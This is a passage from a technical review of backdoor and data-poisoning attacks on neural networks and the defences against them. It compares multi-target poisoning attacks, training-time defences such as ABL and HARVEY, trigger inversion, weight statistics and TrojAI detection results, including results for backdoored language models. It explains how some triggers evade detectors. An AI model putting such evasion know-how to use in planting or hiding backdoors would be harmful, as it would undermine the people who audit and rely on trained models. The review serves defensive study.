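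The optimised assignments had a higher ASR than the usual ones in 58 of 72 comparisons under these defences, at poisoning rates of 0.2% to 0.6%. The average gains were 5.7 points with two targets and 10.8 with five, close to the gains without any defence. With two or five targets, the better assignment seems to raise the ASR before any defence is applied but add little resistance to the defences. With ten targets the gain was larger, at 13.5 points.

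Having several targets is not enough to defeat these defences. In a one-to-N attack, each target has its own trigger, so the attack is in effect several all-to-one attacks in the same network. Wang and colleagues found that IBD-PSC reduced the ASR of such attacks to below 40% whether they had two, five, eight or ten targets, but reduced the ASR of the single-trigger attack that far only when it had two.

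### A separate trigger for every class

In *IU*, the ImageNet attack with 1,000 triggers, the attacker can make the model assign any image to any class by choosing the trigger. The attacker contributes poisoned data but does not control the victim's training.

Poisoning each of 1,000 classes separately would normally take far too many images. Lin and colleagues reduced the number by making the triggers of similar classes reinforce each other. They link similar classes in a graph and train a graph network to produce a faint pattern for each class. The training rewards patterns that fool a public pretrained classifier and penalises visible changes.

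| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per class | ASR, earlier universal attack | ASR, *IU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.86% | 11 | 94.3% | 94.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%, the same as for a clean network. The abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.3% with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but the measured ASR at 0.16% was 72%. The advantage over the earlier attack disappeared once each class had eight or more poisoned images.

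In one test, removing all the links between classes cut the ASR from 91.3% to 15.1%, and adding too many reduced it to 77.6%. CIFAR-10 has too few classes for them to support each other much, and the ASR there was only 23.3% at a 0.16% rate, even though that rate allows eight images per class. Having more classes therefore helps this attack, whereas in an all-to-all attack it gives the network more classes to tell apart.

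Some of the success may not come from poisoning, because the patterns are designed to fool a clean ResNet-18 and the main victim was also a ResNet-18. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the patterns fool a victim trained only on clean data. When the victim was a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the ASR rose from 5.1% at the lowest poisoning rate to 75.4% at a rate of 0.62%, so that network clearly learned from the poisoned images.

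Three removal methods, including fine-pruning, lowered the ASR by only 4 to 8 points. Detection was also poor, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.46 for STRIP and SCALE-UP, and between 0.27 and 0.75 for IBD-PSC. Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable at the lowest poisoning rate, where IBD-PSC's AUROC was 0.27. But an AUROC that far below 0.5 means the score separates clean and poisoned inputs in the wrong direction, so a defender who knew this could reverse the score and get 0.73.

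### Would defences built for several targets do better?

None of the six defences in the CIFAR-10 table was designed for backdoors with several target classes. Detectors that don't assume a single target have done much better, which suggests that much of the gap comes from that assumption rather than from multi-target backdoors being inherently hard to detect.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is designed to detect backdoors with any combination of source and target classes. It searches for a small trigger for every pair of classes, then tries each trigger on all the other pairs. If the network has a backdoor, a trigger found for one of the backdoor's class pairs should also work on its other pairs, because they all share the real trigger. UMD then selects the set of pairs whose triggers transfer best to one another and tests whether those triggers are abnormally small.

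They compared it with Neural Cleanse and K-Arm on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of networks that each detector classified correctly:

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two sources, two targets | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Five sources, five targets | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight sources, eight targets | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| All-to-all, random pairs | 30% | 45% | 95% |
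| No backdoor | 60% | Fixed in advance | 90% |

The researchers set K-Arm's threshold using networks known to be clean or backdoored, an advantage UMD did not have. After UMD identified the pairs, unlearning them reduced the average ASR to 11.2% or less and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 2 points.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that examines only the weights of a network's final layer. It detected all 120 all-to-all backdoors tested, across ten attacks, six network designs and two datasets. On CIFAR-10 it detected only 90% of all-to-one backdoors, so having more targets seems to have made detection easier. The scanner compares the whole layer with the final layers of clean networks, so no single class has to stand out from the others. The attacks used a high poisoning rate of 10%. In the largest test, the scanner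 also flagged 7% of clean CIFAR-10 networks.

Small changes to existing defences can also make them effective against attacks with several target classes. The detector in *DeBackdoor* (2025) found every all-to-all version of WaNet and LIRA in its tests once it searched with images from one source class at a time. The defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), which protects networks that classify the nodes of a graph, normally assumes that poisoned nodes share one label. When it dropped that assumption and treated each suspicious label separately, it cut the ASR of two multi-target attacks from 90.4% to 0% and from 96.0% to 2.2%. The defence for spiking networks, which makes no assumption about the number of targets, reduced the ASR of the all-to-all attack from 63.9% to 16.0%.

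These tests did not include the optimised assignments of Wang and colleagues. Distant targets might make a search over pairs of classes easier, because a clean network should need a large change to turn a cat into a ship, so a small trigger would stand out. But on CIFAR-10 some classes were assigned each other as targets, which could mislead K-Arm, because it treats a change that works in both directions as a sign that two classes are naturally similar.

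The number of classes limits UMD more severely, because ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, far too many to search one by one. UMD detected all ten CIFAR-10 networks that had three separate triggers each, and identified 28 of the 30 triggers, but a network with 1,000 triggers would need a method whose computation grows much more slowly with the number of classes.

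## Defences that act during training

Two of the defences that did badly against several target classes, ABL and V&B, both rely on the observation that a network usually learns a trigger faster than the main task. Most defences that act during training use this difference. They try to identify the poisoned examples during training, then either stop the network from learning the trigger or make it forget the trigger afterwards.

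### How quickly a network learns a trigger

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* tested nine attacks, each with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and the loss always fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were a clean-label wave pattern and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. The network generally learned an attack sooner if its ASR was higher. It also learned a BadNets patch faster at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5% or 1%.

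Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested whether learning a trigger also takes less of a network than learning to recognise objects. They added a two-layer shortcut to a 16-layer network, running from the input to the final classifier, and averaged the predictions of the two branches. Under all five attacks they tried, the shortcut had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch in the early epochs, so two layers were enough to learn a trigger but not to recognise objects well.

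However, loss alone is a poor way to identify poisoned examples. Some poisoned examples have a high loss even when their average loss is low, and by about the 20th epoch many clean examples have a low loss too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, only 26% of the 500 examples with the lowest loss were poisoned.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

ABL therefore starts by widening the gap between the two groups. For the first 20 of its 100 epochs, it replaces the usual loss with:

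L<sub>early</sub> = mean over all examples of sign(ℓ<sub>i</sub> − γ) · ℓ<sub>i</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary loss on example i, and γ is a threshold, usually 0.5. When an example's loss is above γ, training lowers it as usual. When it is below γ, the sign flips and training raises it. This keeps the loss on clean examples from settling near zero, but the loss on poisoned examples falls too fast for this to prevent it. In the BadNets test, the 500 examples with the lowest loss were now all poisoned.

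ABL isolates these 500 examples, which are 1% of the training set. It then trains on the full set for another 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, and spends the last 20 epochs on unlearning:

L<sub>late</sub> = mean of ℓ<sub>i</sub> over the remaining examples − mean of ℓ<sub>i</sub> over the isolated examples

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the isolated examples, a step known as gradient ascent. Both terms are averages, so the 500 isolated examples together carry as much weight as the other 49,500. The 500 can stand in for all 5,000 poisoned examples because they all share the same trigger and target class. When the researchers instead discarded the 500 and retrained the network from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%, because 4,500 poisoned examples remained.

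These were the original results in 2021, averaged over the attacks tested on each dataset:

| Dataset | Attacks | ASR, no defence / ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence / ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% / 7.7% | 83.6% / 84.8% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 99.4% / 7.3% | 96.8% / 95.3% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 4 | 99.6% / 6.0% | 85.5% / 86.9% |

ABL seems to improve clean accuracy on two of the datasets, but the comparison favours it because the researchers used data augmentation (randomly cropped, flipped or partly masked copies of the images) in the middle stage of ABL and not when training the undefended networks. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data reached 89.1% accuracy.

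The 500 isolated examples were often sufficient even at extreme poisoning rates. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the ASR of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. At 70%, it still worked against the BadNets patch, but two of the other attacks kept an ASR above 60%.

### What gets past it

The researchers argue that attackers cannot avoid fast learning, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need many more poisoned examples. Later measurements cast doubt on this. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) retested ABL at a 10% poisoning rate, using the best threshold for each attack. On GTSRB, a ResNet-18 trained with ABL still had an ASR of 97.7% for a blended image and 99.9% for WaNet's warp. Both triggers had an ASR above 99% without a defence, so an attack can be strong and still escape ABL. Blended images had already proved difficult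 in the original tests, with an ASR of 16% to 25% after ABL. The original researchers suspected that such triggers resemble patterns that occur naturally in clean images.

Correct labels seem to matter less. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy attacks. For ABL, measurements support this only for stealthy triggers. In ABL's original evaluation on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0% and 0.1% for two clean-label attacks, and Zhao and Wressnegger measured at most 5.4% for one of them across three datasets. That attack distorts the object so that the network has to rely on the trigger, which probably also makes the trigger quick to learn.

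Poisoning only a few examples should also make isolation harder. If an attacker poisons 50 images, at least 450 of the 500 that ABL isolates must be clean. This concern comes from how the method works, and the available tests do not show ABL failing. At a 1% poisoning rate, ABL reduced the ASR of six attacks to between 0% and 13%, and it also worked when Wang and colleagues tested it with 100 poisoned images.

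### Decoupled training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, proposed a defence that treats a low loss as a sign that an example is clean rather than poisoned. This works because the network learns its features before it sees any labels.

Huang and colleagues found that ordinary training gathers poisoned images into a separate cluster. When they used self-supervised learning instead, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their true class. This method trains a network, without labels, to produce similar features for distorted versions of the same image. No label therefore connected the trigger with the target class, and Huang and colleagues argue that the distortions also damage the trigger.

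Their defence has three stages:

1. Train the feature layers on all the images, without labels.
2. Freeze those layers and train only the final classifying layers, using all the images and their labels.
3. Keep the labels of the examples with the lowest loss, usually half the dataset, and delete the rest. Then fine-tune the whole network on the labelled and unlabelled images together, which is known as semi-supervised learning.

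After the second stage, a triggered truck labelled "cat" still looks like a truck to the network, so it has a high loss and should lose its label. To make such examples stand out, Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for datasets with wrong labels:

ℓ<sub>SCE</sub> = −α log p + β C (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the assigned label, and α, β and C are positive constants. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. The second part ranges only from 0, when p = 1, to βC, when p = 0.

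This filter relies on poisoned examples having wrong labels, so it may miss clean-label poisoned images. In Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 tests, it caught only 50.5% of them, about the same as deleting half of all labels at random, and the ASR was 100%. Dirty-label attacks can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If an attacker poisons CIFAR-10 images at random, about a tenth already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. Zhao and Wressnegger think these images can restore the backdoor.

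Decoupled training can stop attacks that leave labels correct. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested it against the same clean-label attack with half as many poisoned images, and the ASR was 0.1%. In their tests, it failed against an attack whose trigger differs from image to image, with an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10. They attribute this failure to the second stage, which trains the final layers on every label, including the poisoned ones.

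Another weakness appears when the main task is difficult. Zhao and Wressnegger found that all six attacks reached an ASR of 100% on Tiny-ImageNet. The network learned the clean images poorly, so their losses overlapped with those of the poisoned images. Decoupled training is also slow. Gao and colleagues found that it took about 12.7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 53 minutes for ABL.

### Adaptive splitting and its warm-up

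Gao and colleagues' own defence also keeps some labels and deletes others, but it revises the choice at every epoch. The examples that keep their labels form the trusted pool, which begins with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean (100 in total for CIFAR-10). The model still trains on all the other images, without their labels.

The defender's warm-up phase lasts for the first 60 epochs. Every five epochs, the trusted pool gains the ten images with the lowest loss in each class, and by the end of this phase it holds only about 1,200 of the 50,000 images. The pool then expands at once to the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.

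Gao and colleagues tried speeding up the warm-up by adding more images at a time or adding them more often. Clean accuracy rose sooner, but many poisoned images entered the trusted pool and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the clean-label attack. It also failed when they left out the warm-up. Early in training, the network's loss is a poor guide to which labels to trust. Mistakes probably also lead to more mistakes, because the network learns the trigger from poisoned images in the pool, which lowers its loss on other poisoned images and makes them look trustworthy.

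The starting images matter for the same reason. With ten starting images instead of 100, the ASR was above 99% for both the blended-image attack and WaNet. The defence still worked when three of the 100 images were poisoned, but with four the ASR was about 99% or higher for the blended-image and clean-label attacks. The clean images can come from a different dataset. In a version that started from 100 ImageNet images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.5% for four attacks.

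Unusual clean images can have a high loss, as poisoned ones do, so from epoch 90 the method separates them by how much their loss falls with further training. It copies the network, trains the copy on all the labels for one epoch, and compares the losses before and after. The loss on poisoned images drops sharply because the copy quickly learns the trigger, while the loss on difficult clean images changes little. The trusted pool becomes the half of the dataset whose loss fell least. Without this last stage, clean accuracy was only about 80%.

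The difference in this final comparison is smaller when few images are poisoned. When Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images and let the copy update all its layers, more poisoned images got into the pool. Updating only the later layers avoided this, and the ASR stayed below 4% for three attacks.

### Learning the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger took the opposite approach with a defence called HARVEY, which trains a network to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it to identify the poisoned examples. Identifying clean examples requires a network that is good at the main task, and such a network is difficult to train.

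HARVEY first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and marks the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspicious. A new network then learns the suspicious examples and unlearns the others by gradient ascent. HARVEY uses this network to split the dataset again, and the most suspicious examples become the training set for the next round. After 20 rounds, the network has learned the backdoor well and little else. HARVEY then uses the network from the first round to help recover clean images of the target class from the suspicious set, and trains a final network on everything it has classified as clean.

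To split the data, HARVEY uses only the second part of symmetric cross-entropy, C(1 − p), where p is the probability that the backdoored network gives to an example's label. This loss always lies between 0 and C, so the defender can set the threshold at C/2 without knowing how many examples are poisoned. An example is suspicious if p is more than one half.

The two groups' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 can be compared, with some caution. Each row gives the average ASR and clean accuracy over six attacks, five of which appear in both studies. Gao and colleagues mostly used a 5% poisoning rate, and Zhao and Wressnegger mostly 10%:

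| Defence | Gao and colleagues: ASR / clean accuracy | Zhao and Wressnegger: ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% / 94.2% | 100.0% / 93.7% |
| ABL, tuned for each attack | 2.1% / 88.7% | 11.2% / 88.5% |
| Decoupled training | 17.0% / 91.5% | 73.0% / 91.5% |
| Adaptive splitting | 1.1% / 93.3% | Not tested |
| HARVEY | Not tested | 0.9% / 93.6% |

Each group's own method did best in its own tests, but neither study compared the two methods. The older defences did much worse in the second study. Against a blended-image trigger, decoupled training had an attack success rate of 0.7% in the first study and 99.9% in the second. The studies used different poisoning rates and target classes, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

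HARVEY caught 99.7% of the poisoned images in these tests, but about a third of the images it discarded were clean. It took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. It still depends on the network learning the trigger quickly, so it began to miss poisoned images with warped or image-specific triggers when Zhao and Wressnegger raised the loss threshold in its learning step from 0.01 to 0.02. Very low poisoning rates should also be harder for it, since the first suspicious half would contain few poisoned examples to learn from.

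Zhu and colleagues also turned their shortcut experiment into a defence. Their method trains the shortcut and the main network together, with extra loss terms that push the two branches towards different features and predictions. After training, the defender discards the shortcut, which ideally contains the backdoor. The method needs no clean data, and they report that it outperformed ten other defences. They note that a complex trigger is harder for the shortcut to learn early, so the main network may learn it instead.

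*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a 2024 method that isolates poisoned examples in several steps to reduce false alarms, and a 2025 method that uses causal modelling to separate the trigger from the true class. *TimeGuard* (2026) extends training-time defence to time-series forecasting models.

Attackers who know which defence they face can sometimes design triggers that get past it, though adaptive splitting withstood such attacks in tests by Gao and colleagues.

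### Training on every label except the given one

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) uses a different clue, which is that a backdoored network often ranks the true class second for a triggered image. For example, it may label a triggered dog "truck" but rank "dog" next. In one of the paper's BadNets tests, the true class was among the network's top two classes for more than 80% of triggered images.

Their defence first trains a network in the ordinary way, backdoor included. A second network then learns from the first one's predictions, after the method has removed the class named by the label and rescaled the other probabilities:

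q<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>j≠y</sub> p<sub>j</sub> for every class i ≠ y

L<sub>NT</sub> = −Σ<sub>i≠y</sub> q<sub>i</sub><sup>first</sup> log q<sub>i</sub><sup>second</sup>

Here y is the label in the dataset, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a network gives to class i. Suppose a poisoned picture of a dog is labelled "truck", and the first network gives it 90% for "truck", 8% for "dog" and 2% for everything else. The method removes "truck", which raises the share of "dog" to 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, so the second network learns that the picture probably shows a dog. For a clean image, the method removes the correct class, and the second network learns only which other classes the picture resembles.

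This step weakens the backdoor but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 94.4% to 78.3% and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Huo and Wolter then use mutual learning, in which the two networks train together on a small set of trusted images. The second network learns to imitate the first one's predictions to regain clean accuracy, while the first learns to match the second's internal features. The defender keeps the second network.

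With trusted images equal to 5% of the training set, the full method gave these averages:

| Dataset | ASR, before / after | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% / 3.3% | 91.1% / 88.0% |
| GTSRB | 77.8% / 3.8% | 97.0% / 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.9% / 3.9% | 71.6% / 66.3% |

Most of the reduction therefore came from the stage that uses trusted images. ABL, decoupled training and HARVEY do not need such images. Huo and Wolter compared their method only with ways of repairing a finished model, so how it compares with other training-time defences is unknown.

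The first step is harder to justify for clean-label attacks, because removing a poisoned image's label also removes its true class. Huo and Wolter argue that this still weakens the link between the trigger and the target. The step cut the ASR of one clean-label attack from 100% to 46%, but that of another, Narcissus, only from 86% to 72%. After mutual learning, Narcissus still had an ASR of 9%, the highest of the six. Triggers that obscure the object also cause problems. For a trigger that looks like a reflection, the final ASR was 3.6%, but the network gave only 44% of triggered images their true label.

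### Who can use these defences

All of these methods require control over training. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot see which examples the network learned first.

These defences also offer no protection when the attacker runs the training, since the attacker can leave the defence out. WaNet and the attack with image-specific triggers originally assumed that the attacker controls training. To test defences against them, both Gao and colleagues and Zhao and Wressnegger generated the poisoned images in advance and trained the networks themselves, so their results apply only to attackers who supply data. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that happen after training, including one in which flipping a single bit in a deployed model's memory activates the backdoor.

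ABL's gradient ascent step can be reused on a trained model if the defender first reconstructs the trigger. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, researchers reconstructed the trigger using Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images, then applied gradient ascent to images carrying the reconstructed trigger. The ASR of four attacks fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3%.

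## Detecting a backdoor in data, inputs or a finished model

A defender who did not control training, or does not trust it, has to look for a backdoor afterwards. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that any such search needs an assumption about the data or the attack. Without one, a trigger is just another pattern that the network has learned to use. Four kinds of detector are common:

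| Kind of detector | What the defender needs | What it measures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature separation | The training set and a network trained on it | Whether examples with the same label form two groups | Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones |
| Input test | The finished network and an incoming input | How stable the prediction is when the input changes | The trigger outweighs the rest of the image |
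| Trigger inversion | The finished network and, usually, some clean inputs | The smallest change that moves inputs into a class | The trigger is small and works on many inputs |
| Weight statistics | The finished network and, usually, other networks for comparison | How unusual the weights are | Backdoors leave similar traces in different networks |

### Poisoned examples that form their own cluster

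In feature-separation detection, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples, then tests whether the network's features for the examples with each label form one group or two. If they form two, the defender removes the suspicious group and retrains.

Spectral Signatures, a well-known detector of this kind, gives example i in a class the score:

τ<sub>i</sub> = ((r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) · v)²

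Here r<sub>i</sub> is the example's feature list, r̄ is the class average, and v is the direction in which the class's features vary most. If poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, v points towards them and they get the highest scores. Activation Clustering instead splits each class into two clusters and checks whether the split looks natural.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirms that under many earlier attacks, poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's latent space. It offers two explanations. The network may need a very strong trigger signal to outweigh the evidence of what a picture actually shows, such as a truck, and only poisoned examples contain that signal. Or the network may learn the backdoor as a separate task that hardly uses the features for recognising objects.

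On either explanation, poisoned examples should be harder to separate from clean ones when the backdoor depends on the object as well as the trigger. This fits the finding that Activation Clustering raised many false alarms on traffic signs when tested against TaCT, a source-specific attack by Tang and colleagues. But Qi and colleagues found that TaCT's poisoned examples still lie visibly apart from clean ones when the network trains with standard data augmentation, and Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, could separate them. Activation Clustering's trouble with TaCT therefore seems to come more from its clustering method than from its assumption that poisoned and clean examples are separable.

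The assumption can also fail outright. Qi and colleagues designed attacks to suppress the separation, even when the attacker controls only a small part of the training data. These attacks got past existing feature-separation detectors with a high ASR and almost no loss of clean accuracy. So a defender who finds no second cluster can't conclude that the data is clean.

### Tests on single inputs

STRIP and SCALE-UP check inputs while the network is in use. STRIP blends the input with N randomly chosen clean images and measures the average entropy of the predictions:

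H = −(1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>n,i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>n,i</sub>

Here p<sub>n,i</sub> is the probability the network gives class i for the nth blend. Entropy measures uncertainty. With ten classes, it is 3.3 bits when all classes have equal probability, and about 0.1 bits when one class has a probability of 99%. Blending usually makes an ordinary picture harder to classify, but a strong trigger still produces the target class, so STRIP rejects inputs with unusually low entropy.

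SCALE-UP, which amplifies the pixel values by several factors, scores an input by the share of amplified copies that keep the original predicted class.

Backdoors that depend on the object weaken both signals, because blending or amplifying the input also disturbs the object. This fits STRIP's many false alarms under TaCT and SCALE-UP's weak results against attacks with several targets.

For language models, a defender can examine the network's internal state instead of changing the input. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) tested this with linear probes in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which teams built backdoor detectors and government testers ran them on hidden sets of models. A probe subtracts the average internal state when the backdoor is inactive from the average when it is active, then scores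 a new input by how far its state lies in the resulting direction.

The testers trained probes to detect the backdoors in 40 language models. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUROC of 0.993. Most probes reached nearly their full performance by the fourth of 32 layers. The testers also put the trigger's last word into clean inputs to check that the probes weren't just detecting that word, and the best scores hardly changed.

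The probes did better when the models had learned to output the attacker's text immediately after the trigger (an average AUROC of 0.998) than when the text could appear anywhere later (0.865). But the testers trained each probe on examples of the trigger it had to detect, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The results therefore show that the signal exists, but don't show that it is easy to find.

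### Neural Cleanse and trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network. For each class t, it searches for a pattern P and a mask M, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

minimise over M and P: Σ<sub>x</sub> ℓ(f((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ P), t) + λ‖M‖<sub>1</sub>

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class t. The second term is the total size of the mask, weighted by λ. A version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) also penalises ragged masks.

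If class t is the target of a backdoor, a mask about the size of the trigger should be enough. For other classes, the search has to turn many different objects into one, which should take a larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on, and computes an anomaly index for each class:

index<sub>t</sub> = |s<sub>t</sub> − median(s)| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

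MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 20, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100, 110, 110, 120 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, which becomes 14.8 when multiplied by the usual scaling factor of 1.4826. The smallest mask is 80 below the median, so its class has an index of 80 ÷ 14.8, or 5.4, and Neural Cleanse would report that class as the target. If an all-to-all backdoor reduced all ten masks to about 20, none of them would stand out.

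*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) interprets an index above 2 as a more than 95% chance that the model has a backdoor. This is too confident. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a bell curve, each class would fall that far below the median about 2% of the time. With ten classes, about one clean network in five would raise a false alarm. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

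Reconstructing a trigger that works does not prove that a model has a backdoor. *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse could find a highly successful trigger for any class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including classes nobody had attacked. One of the CIFAR-10 triggers looked like an aeroplane and caused the network to classify images as "airplane". Neural Cleanse's search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss even a simple patch.

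Several kinds of backdoor weaken the signal:

- **Source-specific backdoors.** The trigger doesn't move every class, so the search needs a larger change. This helps explain why Neural Cleanse missed most of the backdoors in the TaCT tests and in the 2,160-model MNIST study. Searching each pair of classes separately can restore the signal.
- **Backdoors with several targets.** *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 1.65 for a CIFAR-10 network with several target classes and 1.32 for a clean one. A similar attack with one target scored only 0.81, so an invisible trigger can escape even without the extra targets.
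- **Triggers that are not patches.** A mask and a pattern describe a warp poorly. FeatureRE, a method from the TrojAI programme, also searches the network's internal features. Its detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included WaNet's warp.
- **Dormant backdoors.** *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* describes backdoors that become active only when the user compresses the model. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC above 0.7 in 7 of 36 settings, and even then it failed to identify the real target class.

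Attackers can also train a backdoor specifically to evade trigger inversion while keeping it effective.

Inversion needs further changes to work on text models, because words are discrete and a search can't adjust them gradually as it adjusts pixels. PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. Its AUROC was about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

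The search for a backdoor is much larger in object detectors, which find and label many objects in one picture. According to Reese and colleagues, older scanners averaged 50 hours per model, when the competition allowed ten minutes. A method called ODSCAN narrows the search to promising classes and regions and takes a few hundred seconds. It averaged 94% detection accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

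### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis can look for a backdoor without running the network on any inputs. One TrojAI team summarised each layer using its singular values, which describe the layer's overall structure, and simple statistics such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these summaries to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Checking all the models took less than an hour in most rounds.

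The order of the neurons complicates such comparisons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the network's weights without changing its behaviour, so two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their weights in different places. A second method sorts the weights by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers trained from scratch on traffic signs, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNet traffic-sign classifiers in TrojAI. Most TrojAI models started from pretrained networks, so their neurons were probably already aligned, and sorting threw away useful information about position.

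A simpler test uses only the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In an all-to-one attack, the target class has to score highly on the features of triggered images from every other class, so its row tends to have an unusually large sum. The test checks whether the largest sum is an outlier. Like Neural Cleanse, it can fail when the attack has several targets, because there may be no single outlier. Yu and colleagues' scanner avoids this problem because it examines the final layer as a whole.

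Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as model size increased. They argue that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, while a small one needs larger, more visible changes. They also warn that larger networks produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example networks for training, and that different network designs are hard to compare.

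They expect the same problem when a large network has an easy task, which leaves it with spare capacity. Their results on the number of classes are consistent with this. In a 2022 round on traffic signs, accuracy across all kinds of detector was about 76% for networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for those with 15 or more. In a 2023 object-detection round, it was 73% with fewer than six classes and 83% with six or more.

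### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The scores in their report support this only in part. The table shows the best AUROC they list for each approach:

| TrojAI round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
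| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | Not listed |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not listed |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Inversion had a clear advantage in only one of these rounds, which tested object detectors built from several designs and datasets. The earlier object-detection round used two designs and one dataset, conditions that suit a classifier trained on example networks. Inversion also did well in the first image and text rounds, where the best team's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95. The report's inversion results include perfect scores in two rounds on game-playing agents, but the method behind them measured how sensitive the agents' decisions were to each part of the input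 and did not reconstruct a trigger.

Results for large language models varied even more. In an April 2024 round, four teams had a perfect AUROC, but on only 12 models. One of the winning methods, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model's tendency to continue that output when given its first word, even without the trigger. In a larger test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, against 0.61 for adapted older methods. But in an October 2024 round on models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector scored below 0.6.

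### Natural trojans

A clean network can have weaknesses that resemble a backdoor. If most training pictures of cows show grass, for example, the network may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts natural trojans, and they can cause false alarms.

The testers counted a clean network as a candidate if at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified it. Candidates made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in most rounds. In several rounds, they had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network more robust. Many other networks with the same settings triggered no false alarms, so this doesn't prove that adversarial training was the cause.

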